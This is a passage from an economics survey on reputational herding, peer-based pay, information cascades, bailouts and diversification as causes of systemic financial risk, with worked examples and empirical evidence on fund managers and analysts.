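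*a²x² + a²(1 − x)² − 2abψxy*.

The first two terms together are smallest when he splits the money equally, which is the usual benefit of spreading risk. The last term comes from the comparison with the rival. If the rival's common project does well, the chief executive's pay falls, but his own common project has probably done well too, and that makes up some of the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives his best choice:

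*x = 1/2 + (bψ/2a) × y*.

Without peer comparison, *b* is zero and each chief executive puts half the money in each project. When *b/a* is 0.8 and *ψ* is 0.9, a chief executive whose rival still splits the money equally puts 68 per cent of his own firm's money in the common project. The rival's best response is 74 per cent, his best response to that is 77 per cent, and they settle at 78 per cent each. The table shows the effects, with *a* set at 1.

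| | No peer comparison | *b/a* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the common project | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of the firms' returns | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Variance of each firm's return | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Variance of each chief executive's pay | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Each chief executive has made his own pay much steadier by making his firm riskier and more like its rival. Holmström warned of the same problem with oil executives' pay.

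Shareholders in the model willingly offer such contracts because steadier pay costs them less. They don't mind risk, but they have to pay a chief executive extra to accept an uncertain income. If *ψ* is 0.9, the model's formulas imply that shareholders set *b/a* at about 0.85 and that 81 per cent of the money goes into the common project. If *ψ* is 0.5, they set *b/a* at only 0.29, and the common project's share rises from 50 to 54 per cent. The effect is large only when the projects open to the whole industry give nearly the same results at every firm. Albuquerque and colleagues also find that investors who own shares in both firms want even more peer comparison, because each firm's move into the common project makes the other chief executive's pay steadier too.

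The chief executives would respond in the same way if the comparison served another purpose, such as attracting or identifying able managers. A career that depends on beating rivals could therefore have a similar effect to a contract, as long as rivals' good results harm a manager's prospects in the way that they reduce pay through *b*.

### Borrowing and pay rules

Borrowing makes the effect stronger. Suppose that, without peer comparison, a chief executive would put 0.5 into each project for every 1 of shareholders' money and borrow nothing. With *b/a* at 0.8 and *ψ* at 0.9, he keeps 0.5 in the firm's own project but raises the common project to 1.79, borrowing the extra 1.29. He puts all the borrowed money into the common project because its risk is the only one the comparison helps him offset. The common project makes up 78 per cent of the firm's investments, the same share as without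 borrowing, but the investments are more than twice as large. Shareholders then have even more reason to steady his pay through peer comparison, which pushes him further in the same direction.

Albuquerque and colleagues use the model to criticise the limits that governments placed on bankers' pay after the 2008 financial crisis. A 2013 European Union directive, for example, capped bankers' variable pay at the level of their fixed pay. If a rule halves *a*, shareholders' best response is to halve *b* as well. The ratio *b/a* and the share of money in the common project then stay the same, so the rule reduces effort without making the industry safer.

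The rule makes a chief executive's pay depend less on the firm's results. If the firm can borrow, he can then take larger positions without making his own income more uncertain, so he borrows more. Albuquerque and colleagues prove that systemic risk then rises, provided the common projects are only weakly correlated. They find the same pattern for a limit on average total pay.

Limiting *b* would reduce the common project's share, but with borrowing the overall effect is unclear, because shareholders would also reduce *a* and the chief executive would borrow more. Only a limit on borrowing clearly helps. It reduces the money at risk, although the firms' investments remain just as similar.

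These results are a weak guide to real bonus caps. The European rule limited the bonus itself, and Albuquerque and colleagues argue only informally that their reasoning carries over to it. The main model also leaves out the usual argument for such caps, that bankers gamble because they share in the gains and escape most of the losses. A cap could reduce the temptation for managers of that kind, the ones Rajan had in mind.

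### From similar returns to a shared disaster

Albuquerque and colleagues define systemic risk as the variance of the industry's total return, and they assume that returns follow a normal distribution. In the example above, when one firm has its worst year in a hundred, peer comparison raises the chance that the other does too from about 11 per cent to just over 40 per cent. But normally distributed returns have no tail dependence, so the model would have to be extended to cover a rare disaster that ruins both firms.

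The extension is not entirely straightforward. Suppose the common project is the crash strategy, *a* is 1, *b* is 0.8, and a chief executive must either adopt the strategy fully or avoid it. If only he holds it, a crash cuts his pay by 60 units. If his rival holds it too, a crash cuts his pay by only 12, which supports Rajan. But if he avoids it while his rival holds it, his pay falls by 0.8 units in each ordinary year and rises by 48 in a crash.

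Abstaining has a much higher variance than joining in, but only because variance counts a windfall as risk. The model measures the chief executive's wellbeing with an exponential utility function, so the better choice depends on how risk-averse the executive is. One who hardly minds risk abstains because the strategy loses money on average. A moderately risk-averse one joins in to avoid falling behind in ordinary years. A very risk-averse one abstains because even the reduced loss of 12 is too much to risk. Paying managers relative to their peers can therefore spread a tail risk, but not among all risk-averse managers.

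Firms may also share a disaster without choosing to. Rajan points to the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and investments that had seemed unrelated suddenly fell together. Managers who expected one position to offset losses on another lost on both.

Imitation can produce extreme outcomes even when the underlying conditions are not extreme. Klemens (2013), in *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes*, simulates 10,000 people who each decide whether to buy something. Their private tastes follow a normal distribution, but they also like to do what others do, to a degree measured by *α*. A person with taste *t* buys if *t > α(1 − 2k)*, where *k* is the proportion who buy.

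Each person's decision affects everyone else's, so small changes in taste can have large effects. When opinion is evenly divided, a change that would by itself persuade 1 per cent more people to buy raises the total by about 5 per cent if *α* is 1, and by about 23 per cent if *α* is 1.2. Klemens ran the simulation 20,000 times for each value of *α*. With weak imitation, the proportion who bought followed a normal distribution. With strong imitation, most people made the same choice, so when *α* was 1.6, either about 10 per cent or about 90 per cent bought. The results resembled daily share returns only in a narrow range between the two. Those returns mostly stay near the middle but reach extremes far more often than a normal distribution predicts.

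Klemens lists several reasons why fund managers might imitate one another, including fear of being fired if the herd does well and they don't, but he assumes that people want to imitate. His model describes how many people buy, not how much they lose or whether their firms survive. It shows how copying can cause sudden large movements in demand, but it isn't evidence that comparison with peers causes the copying.

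### When shareholders can restrain the race

The shareholders in Albuquerque's main model are indifferent to risk, so they have no reason to resist a move into the common project. In *Contractual externalities and systemic risk*, Ozdenoren and Yuan (2017) allow shareholders to be risk-averse too, and find that peer comparison does them no harm under some conditions but leads to excessive risk under others.

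In this model an industry has many firms, and each firm's output is *he + u*, where *e* is the manager's effort or the scale of a project, *h* is an industry-wide productivity level that nobody knows in advance, and *u* is luck specific to the firm. More effort raises expected output but also makes the firm more dependent on *h*. A manager can be paid for the firm's own result, for the gap between that result and the industry average, or for both. The gap is *h(e − ē) + u*, where *ē* is average effort. A manager who works as hard as average therefore removes industry risk from the part of his pay that depends on the gap, much as Albuquerque's chief executives do by choosing similar projects.

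Owners who can measure their own firm's performance well can control this risk-taking by tying part of the manager's pay to the firm's own result, so that he bears some of the industry risk he creates. Ozdenoren and Yuan prove that the owners' separate choices then match those of a planner who wants the best outcome for all the owners together. This may explain why some executives seem to be paid for luck when their whole industry does well. The firms' owners may be deliberately exposing them to industry risk so that they don't take on too much of it.

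When a firm's own result is hard to interpret, for example because excitement about a new technology has raised every share price in the industry, owners rely on comparing its share price with other firms', which cancels out the effect of the excitement. In the extreme case, they give the manager the whole gap between the firm's result and the industry average. The owners are left with *hē*, which depends only on how hard other firms' managers work. They therefore have no reason to restrain their own manager, even though his effort adds to the risk that all the other owners bear.

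In a boom, this leads to too much effort and too much industry risk. In a slump it can lead to too little, because each owner finds it expensive to make a manager work harder than the rest. For example, suppose the manager's risk aversion is 2, the owner's is 0.5, and *h* and *u* each have a variance of 1. If owners can use only peer comparison, managers put in about 10 per cent more effort than the planner would choose when owners expect *h* to be 3, and about 3 per cent less when they expect it to be 1.

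Ozdenoren and Yuan propose weakening peer-based pay in booms and strengthening it in slumps. They expect excessive risk-taking to be more likely in industries that are new or going through large technological changes than in mature ones. However, their planner considers only owners and managers. The model leaves out depositors, customers and taxpayers, so even when owners' choices are best for the owners, the industry could still be taking more risk than is good for everyone else.

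### When career worries make a manager avoid risk

Managers sometimes avoid a risky investment to protect their careers, which need not contradict Rajan. In *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility*, Guerrieri and Kondor (2012) show how the effect of career concerns depends on the probability of default. In their model, some managers know whether a risky bond will default, and the rest know only the probability. Investors want informed managers, so they dismiss anyone whose choice turns out to be wrong.

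A simple example from their paper shows how this affects the bond's price. Let *q* be the chance of default and *p* the price of a bond that pays 1 if it doesn't default and nothing if it does. A safe asset pays *R* for every 1 invested. The manager keeps a fraction *γ* of whatever the fund earns, and keeping his job is worth *W* to him. He keeps it if he bought the bond and it paid, or if he bought the safe asset and the bond defaulted. For uninformed managers to be willing to hold either asset, the two must be equally attractive:

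*(1 − q)(γ/p + W) = γR + qW*.

Rearranging this gives the extra return that the bond must pay on average, compared with the safe asset:

*(1 − q)/p − R = (2q − 1)W/γ*.

If default is more likely than not, the right-hand side is positive. Managers hold the bond only if it pays extra, because they will probably lose their jobs if they buy it. If default is less likely than not, the right-hand side is negative. Managers then accept a lower average return than the safe asset offers, because an uninformed manager who buys the bond will probably have made the same choice as the informed ones.

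Rare disasters fall into the second category. Suppose the safe asset pays 5 per cent, the chance of default is 2 per cent, and *W/γ* is 0.01, so keeping the job is worth as much to the manager as his share of one extra percentage point of return. The bond would have to promise 7.1 per cent to match the safe asset on average. Managers buy it when it promises 6.2 per cent, even though it then returns only 4.0 per cent on average. If the chance of default were 60 per cent, they would demand an average return 0.2 points above the safe one. Prices therefore react more strongly to changes in default risk than they would if managers had no career concerns.

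The main version of the model excludes very low default probabilities because, at those probabilities, career concerns could push the bond's promised return below the safe rate. Guerrieri and Kondor still apply their reasoning to assets with a risk of a crash. They support Rajan on this point, because a manager who refuses a small chance of disaster will usually look wrong.

They reach this result without herding, however. Each manager chooses without regard to what the others choose, and investors judge him only on whether he was right, so sharing a loss with other managers would not save his job.

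Career worries also don't lead all the managers to hold the bond. The supply of bonds in the model doesn't depend on their price, so when more managers want them, the price rises and no additional risk is created. For the whole industry to become more exposed, someone has to respond to the high price by creating more risky assets. Rajan expected banks to do this. They can sell much of the risk in their loans, so in a housing boom they have reason to supply whatever mortgages investors want.

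## Other models that produce shared exposures

Managers could suffer large losses together even if they didn't care about their reputations and their pay didn't depend on their peers. They might copy a rival because they think the rival knows more than they do. Bank managers might take the same risks because they expect the government to rescue banks that fail together. Or managers might each diversify so widely that they all hold much the same portfolio. An observer who sees only the shared loss can't distinguish these explanations from reputational herding, but their other predictions differ.

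### Following people who may know more

Economists first modelled information cascades in 1992 in two papers, one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch and the other by Banerjee. In Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, people who decide one after another end up copying earlier decisions instead of using their own information, and Banerjee shows that this is inefficient.

Bikhchandani and Sharma explain the mechanism with three investors called Angela, Bob and Claire. An investment is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, and each investor privately receives a good or bad signal about it. Each can see what earlier investors did, but not their signals. Suppose the signals are right 70 per cent of the time.

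Angela has nobody to follow, so she acts on her own signal, which is good, and invests. If Bob's signal is also good, he invests too. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and he flips a coin. Suppose he invests. Claire now knows that Angela's signal was good and that Bob's probably was. Even if her own signal is bad, she puts the chance of success at 57 per cent, so she invests. David, who is next, knows that Claire would have invested whatever her signal, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was in, so he invests too, as does everyone after him.

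A cascade like this starts as soon as the people who have invested outnumber those who have declined by two, or the reverse. With these signals, there is a 79 per cent chance that Claire is already in one. About a quarter of cascades go the wrong way, which is only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate of someone deciding alone. If the first ten people had all acted on their own signals, those after them could have followed a majority that is wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. But Claire would have to turn down an investment she thinks will probably succeed, for the benefit of strangers.

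The order of the signals can also matter more than their balance. With two good signals and two bad ones, everybody invests if the good ones come first, and nobody invests if the bad ones do.

Claire behaves much like manager B in the Scharfstein and Stein model, but B has a reason to copy only if his employers can see his decision, whereas Claire would make the same choice even if nobody knew about it. She also thinks the investment is a good one, so a cascade cannot explain managers who privately expected a disaster and joined in anyway.

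Cascades also break easily because they rest on so little information. In the example, one public report as accurate as a single private signal can break one, even after a hundred people have invested. If the report is bad, the next person with a bad signal will put the chance of success at 36 per cent and decline. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard reputational herds as fragile too, since everyone is following the first manager's signal. But in the earlier example with correlated signals, B would copy A despite his own bad signal unless the chance of success was below about 12 per cent, so it would take much worse news to make him stop.

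In all these examples the investment costs the same however many people have bought it, whereas share prices rise as people buy. Suppose Angela's purchase raises the price from 0 to 0.4, which is what the investment is worth given one good signal. Bob will then buy only if his own signal is good, because he will think the investment is worth about 0.69 with a good signal and 0 with a bad one. His decision therefore reveals his signal, and no cascade starts. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky found that herding can return if the market doesn't know how well informed its traders are, because people may then mistake a poorly informed crowd for a well-informed one.

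Cascades are therefore more plausible where prices are fixed or slow to adjust. Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, suggest several such cases, including insurers deciding which kinds of risk to cover and companies deciding whether to borrow. Another is banks deciding whether to write down bad loans, which they had already used as an example of managers protecting their reputations.

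### A rescue for those who fail together

Bank owners may prefer to fail at the same time as their rivals. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer modelled this in 2007 under the name "too many to fail", and *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) summarises their model. If one of two banks fails, the other can buy it at a profit, but if both fail, the government rescues them. The banks will try to fail together if the rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival.

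Suppose two banks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year. Buying a failed rival is worth 3. A bank is rescued only if both fail, which is worth 5 to it, and a bank that fails alone gets nothing. If their risks are independent, each bank has a 9 per cent chance of buying its rival and a 1 per cent chance of a rescue, worth 0.32 in total. If they hold the same risk, each has a 10 per cent chance of a rescue, worth 0.50. They therefore choose the same risk, and the chance that both fail in a year rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If a rescue were worth only 2, independent risks would be worth 0.29 and a shared one 0.20, so the banks would choose independent risks.

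The government would like to announce that it will never rescue a bank. If the two banks believed this, they would take different risks and would seldom fail together. But once both have failed, no healthy bank is left to take over their business, and a rescue does less damage than a collapse. The banks know that the government will change its mind, so they ignore the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to promise beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out once the banks have failed.

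Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that the government rescues banks that fail together, and Farhi and Tirole explain why it would. A central bank can help struggling banks by lowering interest rates, but it cannot lower them for those banks alone. Cheap borrowing also funds wasteful projects elsewhere in the economy, and this waste is about the same whether one bank needs help or all of them do. The central bank will therefore lower rates only when many banks are in trouble.

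In an example with figures that fit their formulas, a bank receives 10 in safe cash for every 100 it invests. There is a 15 per cent chance of a crisis, in which the bank must put in another 100 or lose the investment, but can promise new lenders repayments of only 90. A cautious bank keeps its 10 in cash to cover the gap. A bold bank promises that cash to short-term lenders so that it can invest more at the start, which leaves it 10 short in a crisis. The central bank can save it by lowering interest rates until a promise to repay 90 raises 100. The table shows how much investment each bank completes on average for every 1 of its own money.

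| | Rates stay normal in a crisis | Central bank cuts rates in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious bank | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bold bank | 6.3 | 7.4 |

In Farhi and Tirole's model, if most banks are cautious, the central bank has no reason to cut rates, and a bank doesn't gain by being bold. If most are bold and cutting rates wouldn't do too much harm, the central bank cuts them, and a cautious bank falls behind. They conclude that "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Either widespread caution or widespread boldness can sustain itself.

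When banks in the model can choose the circumstances in which they get into trouble, every bank chooses to be in trouble when the others are. The danger can be anything, as long as all the banks share it. In standard finance theory, by contrast, a company has reason to be different, because investors charge it more for capital if its results move with the market.

The theory therefore predicts that banks will be ruined in the same circumstances, though they may otherwise differ. Two banks could run different businesses, with unrelated profits in ordinary years, and still both depend on the same short-term lenders. In January 2007, for instance, investment vehicles that Citibank had promised to support had issued short-term debt equal to 77 per cent of the bank's equity. For ABN Amro the figure was 201 per cent. On average, the vehicles had to renew this debt within a month. These figures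 fit the theory, but bankers might have taken the same risk simply because they never imagined that lenders would stop lending.

Under the rescue theory, shareholders gain and other people pay, so an owner who ran his own bank would behave like a hired manager. In the Scharfstein and Stein model, by contrast, B's investors can lose money because he copies. The rescue theory also predicts that banks will share more risk where they are more confident of a rescue, and that the effect will disappear in industries that no government would rescue. Breaking up large banks would not help in Farhi and Tirole's main model, because the central bank's decision depends on how much of the whole sector is in trouble.

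There is some evidence that governments behave as the theory assumes. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail*, studied bank failures in 21 emerging-market countries during the 1990s. Governments were less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, even after Brown and Dinç allowed for the bank's size and the state of the economy. The study concerns what governments do once banks are failing, not whether bankers foresee this and choose their risks accordingly.

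### Safer firms that fail together

Firms can also expose themselves to the same disaster by trying to reduce their own risk. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification makes a bank less likely to fail but makes a systemic crisis more likely.

Suppose there are two banks and two assets whose losses are independent and follow the same normal distribution. A bank fails if it loses more than two standard deviations of a single asset's return. Each bank could hold one asset, split its money equally between them, or do something in between.

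| | One asset each | Three-quarters in one, a quarter in the other | Half in each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A given bank fails | 2.3% | 0.57% | 0.23% |
| Exactly one bank fails | 4.4% | 0.96% | never |
| Both banks fail | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.23% |

In the middle column, each bank puts its larger share in a different asset. A bank that cares only about its own safety will put half in each, which makes it a tenth as likely to fail as if it held one asset. But if both banks do this, they hold the same portfolio and are more than four times as likely to fail together.

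If a joint failure is only twice as bad as a single one, society is still better off when both banks divide their money equally. In this example, the middle column becomes better than equal division only if a joint failure is at least seven times as bad as a single one. Wagner finds that full diversification is undesirable when a systemic crisis has costs of its own, and that the best amount of diversification may then be very low.

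Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study the same conflict between the portfolios that banks want and those that would best protect the system. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how different they are from one another. They suggest encouraging "diverse diversification", in which every bank spreads its risks but in its own way.

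An example in *Systemic risk from investment similarities* shows that the overlap between funds can change without changing how diversified each one is. Two funds each divide their money equally among three assets. A shock wipes out an asset that both hold, and one fund has to sell its other assets, which pushes down their prices. The funds' combined value falls by 67 per cent if the ruined asset is the only one they share, and by 75 per cent if they also share a second.

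Each bank would make the same choice even if it had no rivals to watch. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this spurious herding and consider it efficient, but it is no longer efficient when a joint failure does extra damage to other people.

Diversification makes each firm safer, whereas the peer-based pay that Albuquerque and colleagues studied makes each firm riskier. If firms have grown more alike, a regulator can therefore get some evidence of the cause by checking whether each has become more or less likely to fail on its own.

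Supervisors sometimes make banks more alike. *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* (Goodhart and Wagner, 2012) argues that banks' risk-management systems have become nearly identical, partly because regulators encourage "best practice". Banks with the same system detect the same danger at the same time and all try to sell. Something similar happened in the 1987 stock market crash, when many large investors were following strategies that called for selling after prices fell.

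### Charging banks for their part in joint failure

Goodhart and Wagner propose that a bank should need more capital if its results move closely with those of the rest of the sector. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before lenders suffer any. The requirement would leave banks that are likely to fail together better able to absorb losses, and give every bank a reason to differ from the others. Regulators could keep the average requirement unchanged by lowering it for unusual banks, and each bank could find its own cheapest way to differ. In the example with two banks, failing together was worth 0.18 more a year than keeping risks separate, so the extra capital would have to cost each bank at least that much a year.

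The main difficulty is measuring a bank's part in a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Goodhart and Wagner suggest using the correlation between a bank's profits or share price and an index of the whole sector. They prefer share prices, which reflect what investors expect, but these all tend to move together in a crisis, so the charge would rise just when banks were short of capital. They propose ranking banks against one another instead. A ranking is steadier, but because some bank always comes last, it cannot show whether banks as a whole have become more alike.

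Correlations would also fail to reveal the crash strategy described earlier. Until the crash, a bank using the strategy earns a constant extra point, which doesn't change the correlation between its profits and other banks' profits. Every bank could adopt the strategy and the correlations would stay the same. Share prices would reflect the danger only if investors had noticed it.

Farhi and Tirole would limit short-term debt or, equivalently, make banks hold enough reserves to survive a crisis, which doesn't require measuring similarity. If every bank in the example had to keep its 10 in cash, none would need lower interest rates and the central bank would have no reason to cut them. Paying banks to hold reserves would backfire, because they could use the subsidy to grow, which would make a rescue more likely. The requirement is also difficult to enforce. In an earlier version of the model,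 banks met it with cheap assets that could become worthless, and the more banks did this, the safer it was for the next one to do the same. Acharya and Yorulmazer later suggested helping healthy banks buy failed ones, so that surviving when others fail becomes more profitable.

A capital charge also works better against some motives than others. It falls on shareholders, so it should influence a bank whose shareholders want a rescue or a diversified portfolio. A manager who copies to protect his career may keep copying unless the shareholders also change how they judge him. In a cascade, publishing what each investor knew would help more, since people copy only because they cannot see one another's information.

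### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows how much each explanation predicts that shared exposure depends on things an outsider might observe. Some of the differences are less clear in practice. For example, older managers might copy less because they have learned more, so a cascade could look like an effect of career concerns. Several causes can also operate in the same bank.

| Explanation | Manager's age | Peer-based pay | Expected rescue | Employers cannot see the choice | Each firm's own risk |
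| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputational herding | Matters, but models disagree on the direction | Not needed | No effect | Copying stops | Could rise or fall |
| Pay tied to peers | No direct effect | Increases sharing | Not needed | No effect if pay still depends on results | Rises |
| Information cascade | No direct effect | No effect | No effect | Copying continues | Could rise or fall |
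| Joint rescue | No effect | Not needed | Increases sharing | No effect | Rises unless the rescue comes |
| Diversification | No effect | No effect | Not needed | No effect | Falls |

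## Evidence from who is dismissed and who makes bold forecasts

If agents copy their peers to protect their careers, those with the least secure careers should copy most, and an agent who fails after going his own way should suffer more than one who fails with the crowd. Economists have looked for both patterns among fund managers, stock analysts, economic forecasters and writers of investment newsletters, because outsiders can see what each of these people chose and how it turned out.

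### Which fund managers lose their jobs

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 people who each had sole charge of an American share fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Their data contain 1,320 observations, each covering one manager at one fund for one year. In 242 of these, the manager had left the fund by the start of the next year. Of those who left, 38 reappeared managing more money, which they count as a promotion. Another 106 reappeared managing less, and 98 disappeared from the database. They count these last two groups, 204 cases in all, as terminations, although some of the managers may have left by choice. Only four of those who disappeared were over 60, so retirement explains few of the disappearances.

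The measure of performance is alpha, the return a fund earns above or below what its exposure to the stock market would predict. On average, 15.5 per cent of managers lost their posts each year. A manager of average age, about 44, was 7 percentage points more likely to lose his post if his alpha was ten percentage points below the average manager's. For a manager ten years younger, the same shortfall raised the likelihood by 14 percentage points.

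A fund's result for the year can include months under the new manager, so the change of manager might have caused the poor result. Chevalier and Ellison checked this in 109 cases where they knew the month of departure. Annual returns averaged −6.1 per cent before the manager left and −0.5 per cent afterwards, so the poor results came under the manager who was replaced.

For managers under 45, each point below the market raised the chance of losing the post by 1.7 points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only 0.3. A bet equally likely to leave a young manager 5 points above or below the market would therefore raise his risk of dismissal by 3.5 points on average, because losing adds 8.6 points and winning removes 1.6. Older managers' risk depended much less on their results, and gains and losses affected it about equally.

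These findings fit Holmström's account, in which employers know less about a young manager and so learn more from each result. Chevalier and Ellison point out that older managers may instead have become hard to remove, or that fund companies may replace managers only to please customers. Customers do seem to respond, since replacing the manager after a bad year nearly halved the effect of that year's result on the flow of investors' money.

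Later work also finds that results matter. *The Career Paths of Mutual Fund Managers* reports that managers who trail their peers are more likely to lose their jobs, but that those who survive ten years or more generally do not beat the market. Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014), in *Performance Isn't Everything*, find that careers depend largely on past returns and flows of investors' money, though women were less likely to be promoted than comparable men. Fund companies therefore judge managers against their peers, whether or not this identifies the able ones.

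### The price of an unusual portfolio

Chevalier and Ellison also tested whether a manager's choices affected his job security apart from their effect on his results. They measured how far each fund differed from the average fund of its type in three ways: how it divided its money among ten industries, how much risk it took unrelated to the market, and how strongly it moved with the market. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a manager's chance of losing his job if his fund was one standard deviation further from the average.

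| | Age 35, trailed the market | Age 35, beat the market | Age 45, trailed the market | Age 45, beat the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Risk unrelated to the market | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |
| Exposure to the market | +3.2 | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

Only three of these estimates (4.5, 5.5 and 2.7) are statistically significant, and all three are for managers who trailed the market. A young manager who fell behind with an unusual portfolio was more likely to lose his job than one who fell equally far behind with an ordinary portfolio. This supports Keynes's 1931 remark that a banker is better off being ruined along with his fellows than alone.

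The evidence does not support Keynes's stronger claim of 1936, that failing conventionally is better for reputation than succeeding unconventionally. For a 35-year-old manager who beat the market, holding an unusual mix of industries added an estimated 2 percentage points to the risk of dismissal, whereas trailing the market by 5 points with an ordinary portfolio added 8.6. Success with an unusual mix also raised the manager's chance of promotion by 1.9 points, a large increase given that only 2.8 per cent of observations ended in promotion.

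The test compares managers' portfolios and doesn't show whether their peers also lost money, but the differences between years give a hint about shared losses. Among managers with the same performance relative to the market, the chance of losing their posts was roughly 4 percentage points higher in 1994, the worst of the three years for the industry, than in 1993, the best. This difference is not statistically significant in the main estimates, and it may only reflect fund companies cutting jobs when less money comes in. Still, it doesn't support the idea that employers become more forgiving when everyone has a bad year.

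Fund companies might also penalise unusual portfolios for reasons unrelated to ability. A company that sells a growth fund has told investors roughly how it will invest, and they may complain if the manager does something else. Companies may also give younger managers less freedom, so a young manager who keeps to the usual portfolio may be obeying his employer rather than protecting his reputation for ability.

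### How much more conventional younger managers are

Managers ten years younger than average held portfolios about 11 per cent closer to the typical mix of industries for their type of fund. Their portfolios were also 12 per cent closer to the typical level of risk unrelated to the market and 11 per cent closer to the typical market exposure. These results contradict Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers exaggerate what they know. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that the difference arises because young managers in Prendergast and Stole's model already know how good their information is and want to prove it, while real fund managers may discover their ability only as their employers do.

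The differences by age are small. A ten-year age gap corresponds to a fifth of a standard deviation in how unusual a manager's mix of industries is. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, the estimates in the table imply that conforming that much more would lower the risk of dismissal by about 0.9 percentage points. Age, fund size, fund type and the year together explain only 8 to 10 per cent of the variation in how unusual the portfolios were. Career concerns may push young managers towards the average, but funds still differed widely.

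Managers of large funds were more conventional too. A fund ten times as large was closer to the typical mix of industries by about as much as a fund whose manager was eight years younger. This fits Rajan's view that established managers are the most likely to herd, because managers of large funds have more fee income to protect. But large funds also have difficulty putting much of their money into a small industry, so size alone could make them more conventional.

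Managers' incentives may have changed since the 1990s. Chung (2017), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, finds that in more recent years successful funds attracted less new money, investors became more likely to withdraw money from poorly performing funds, and managers changed how much risk they took. *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a research survey by Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), still lists career concerns among the main incentives, but the size of their effect may now differ from the 1992–1994 estimates.

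### Stock analysts and the value of their own information

Brokerage analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors treat the average forecast as the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found much the same pattern as among fund managers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. When accuracy was equal, the same was true after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus.

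According to Chevalier and Ellison, an earlier version of the study showed that younger analysts' forecasts were closer to the consensus and tended to come out later than older analysts' forecasts. An analyst who waits can copy others, as manager B does in the Scharfstein and Stein model. The analyst also has more time to learn about the company, which could bring the forecast closer to the consensus without any copying.

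Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had accurate records or worked at large brokerages, and less likely if they followed many industries. An analyst who follows many industries probably knows less about each, so has good reason to rely on other people's forecasts.

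An honest forecaster who has little information can look like a herder. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn 100, and an analyst's own research suggests 110. If the two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best forecast is 105. If the analyst is new and the errors in his research are typically twice as large as those in the consensus, his own estimate should get only a fifth of the weight, and the best forecast is 102. A newcomer who publishes 102 is closer to the consensus than an experienced colleague who publishes 105, but neither is herding, because each is publishing his best forecast. The newcomer would be herding if he moved his forecast even closer to the consensus, for example to 101.

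A test for herding therefore has to estimate how much weight each analyst should give their own information. Chen and Jiang made this estimate in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* and found that analysts on average give their own information too much weight, which is the opposite of herding. Newcomers could still conform more than experienced analysts if they overweight their own information less. Clements (2017) shows a similar problem in research on economic forecasters in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, where the usual tests can indicate herding when forecasters disagree for other reasons.

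Chen and Jiang also found that analysts overweight their information most when it is more favourable than the consensus. When it is less favourable, they overweight it less and may even underweight it. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, offer a reason. Among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus made better career moves. Optimism mattered more and accuracy less when analysts covered shares that their own firm was helping to sell, and during the stock-market mania of the late 1990s.

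If optimism helps analysts' careers, many investors could be exposed to the same loss even if no analyst copies another. Each analyst would have reason to play down bad news, so the consensus would understate the danger. Measures of boldness that treat optimistic and pessimistic departures from the consensus alike would not detect this effect.

### Forecasters who gain from standing out

Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economic forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. He used forecasts *Business Week* published at the end of each year from 1971 to 1992. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes the sample as 118 economists and 15 computer models. An economist's forecast of growth in national output was 0.22 percentage points further from the consensus for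 each additional ten years of experience. Growth was often only 2 or 3 per cent at the time.

This looks like the pattern among fund managers, but the cause seems different. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while 11 who founded consulting firms under their own names became much bolder. Lamont attributed this to the publicity that radical forecasts brought them.

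Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model this motive. In their model all forecasters have the same information, and employers pay them for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right. Those who make the same correct forecast share the publicity. Suppose 40 forecasters agree that growth has a 25 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, a 50 per cent chance of being 3 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of being 4 per cent. If only accuracy mattered, all of them would choose 3. If only publicity mattered, 10 would choose 2, 20 would choose 3 and 10 would choose 4, because each would then have the same expected share. Half of them would publish a number they thought less likely than 3.

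In twenty years of forecasts from a business newsletter, Laster and colleagues found that independent forecasters strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to it. The press celebrates the most accurate forecaster and rarely draws attention to the worst, so a forecaster who stands alone gains more by being right than they lose by being wrong. In Yoon's model, a follower with weak information contradicts the leader under those conditions.

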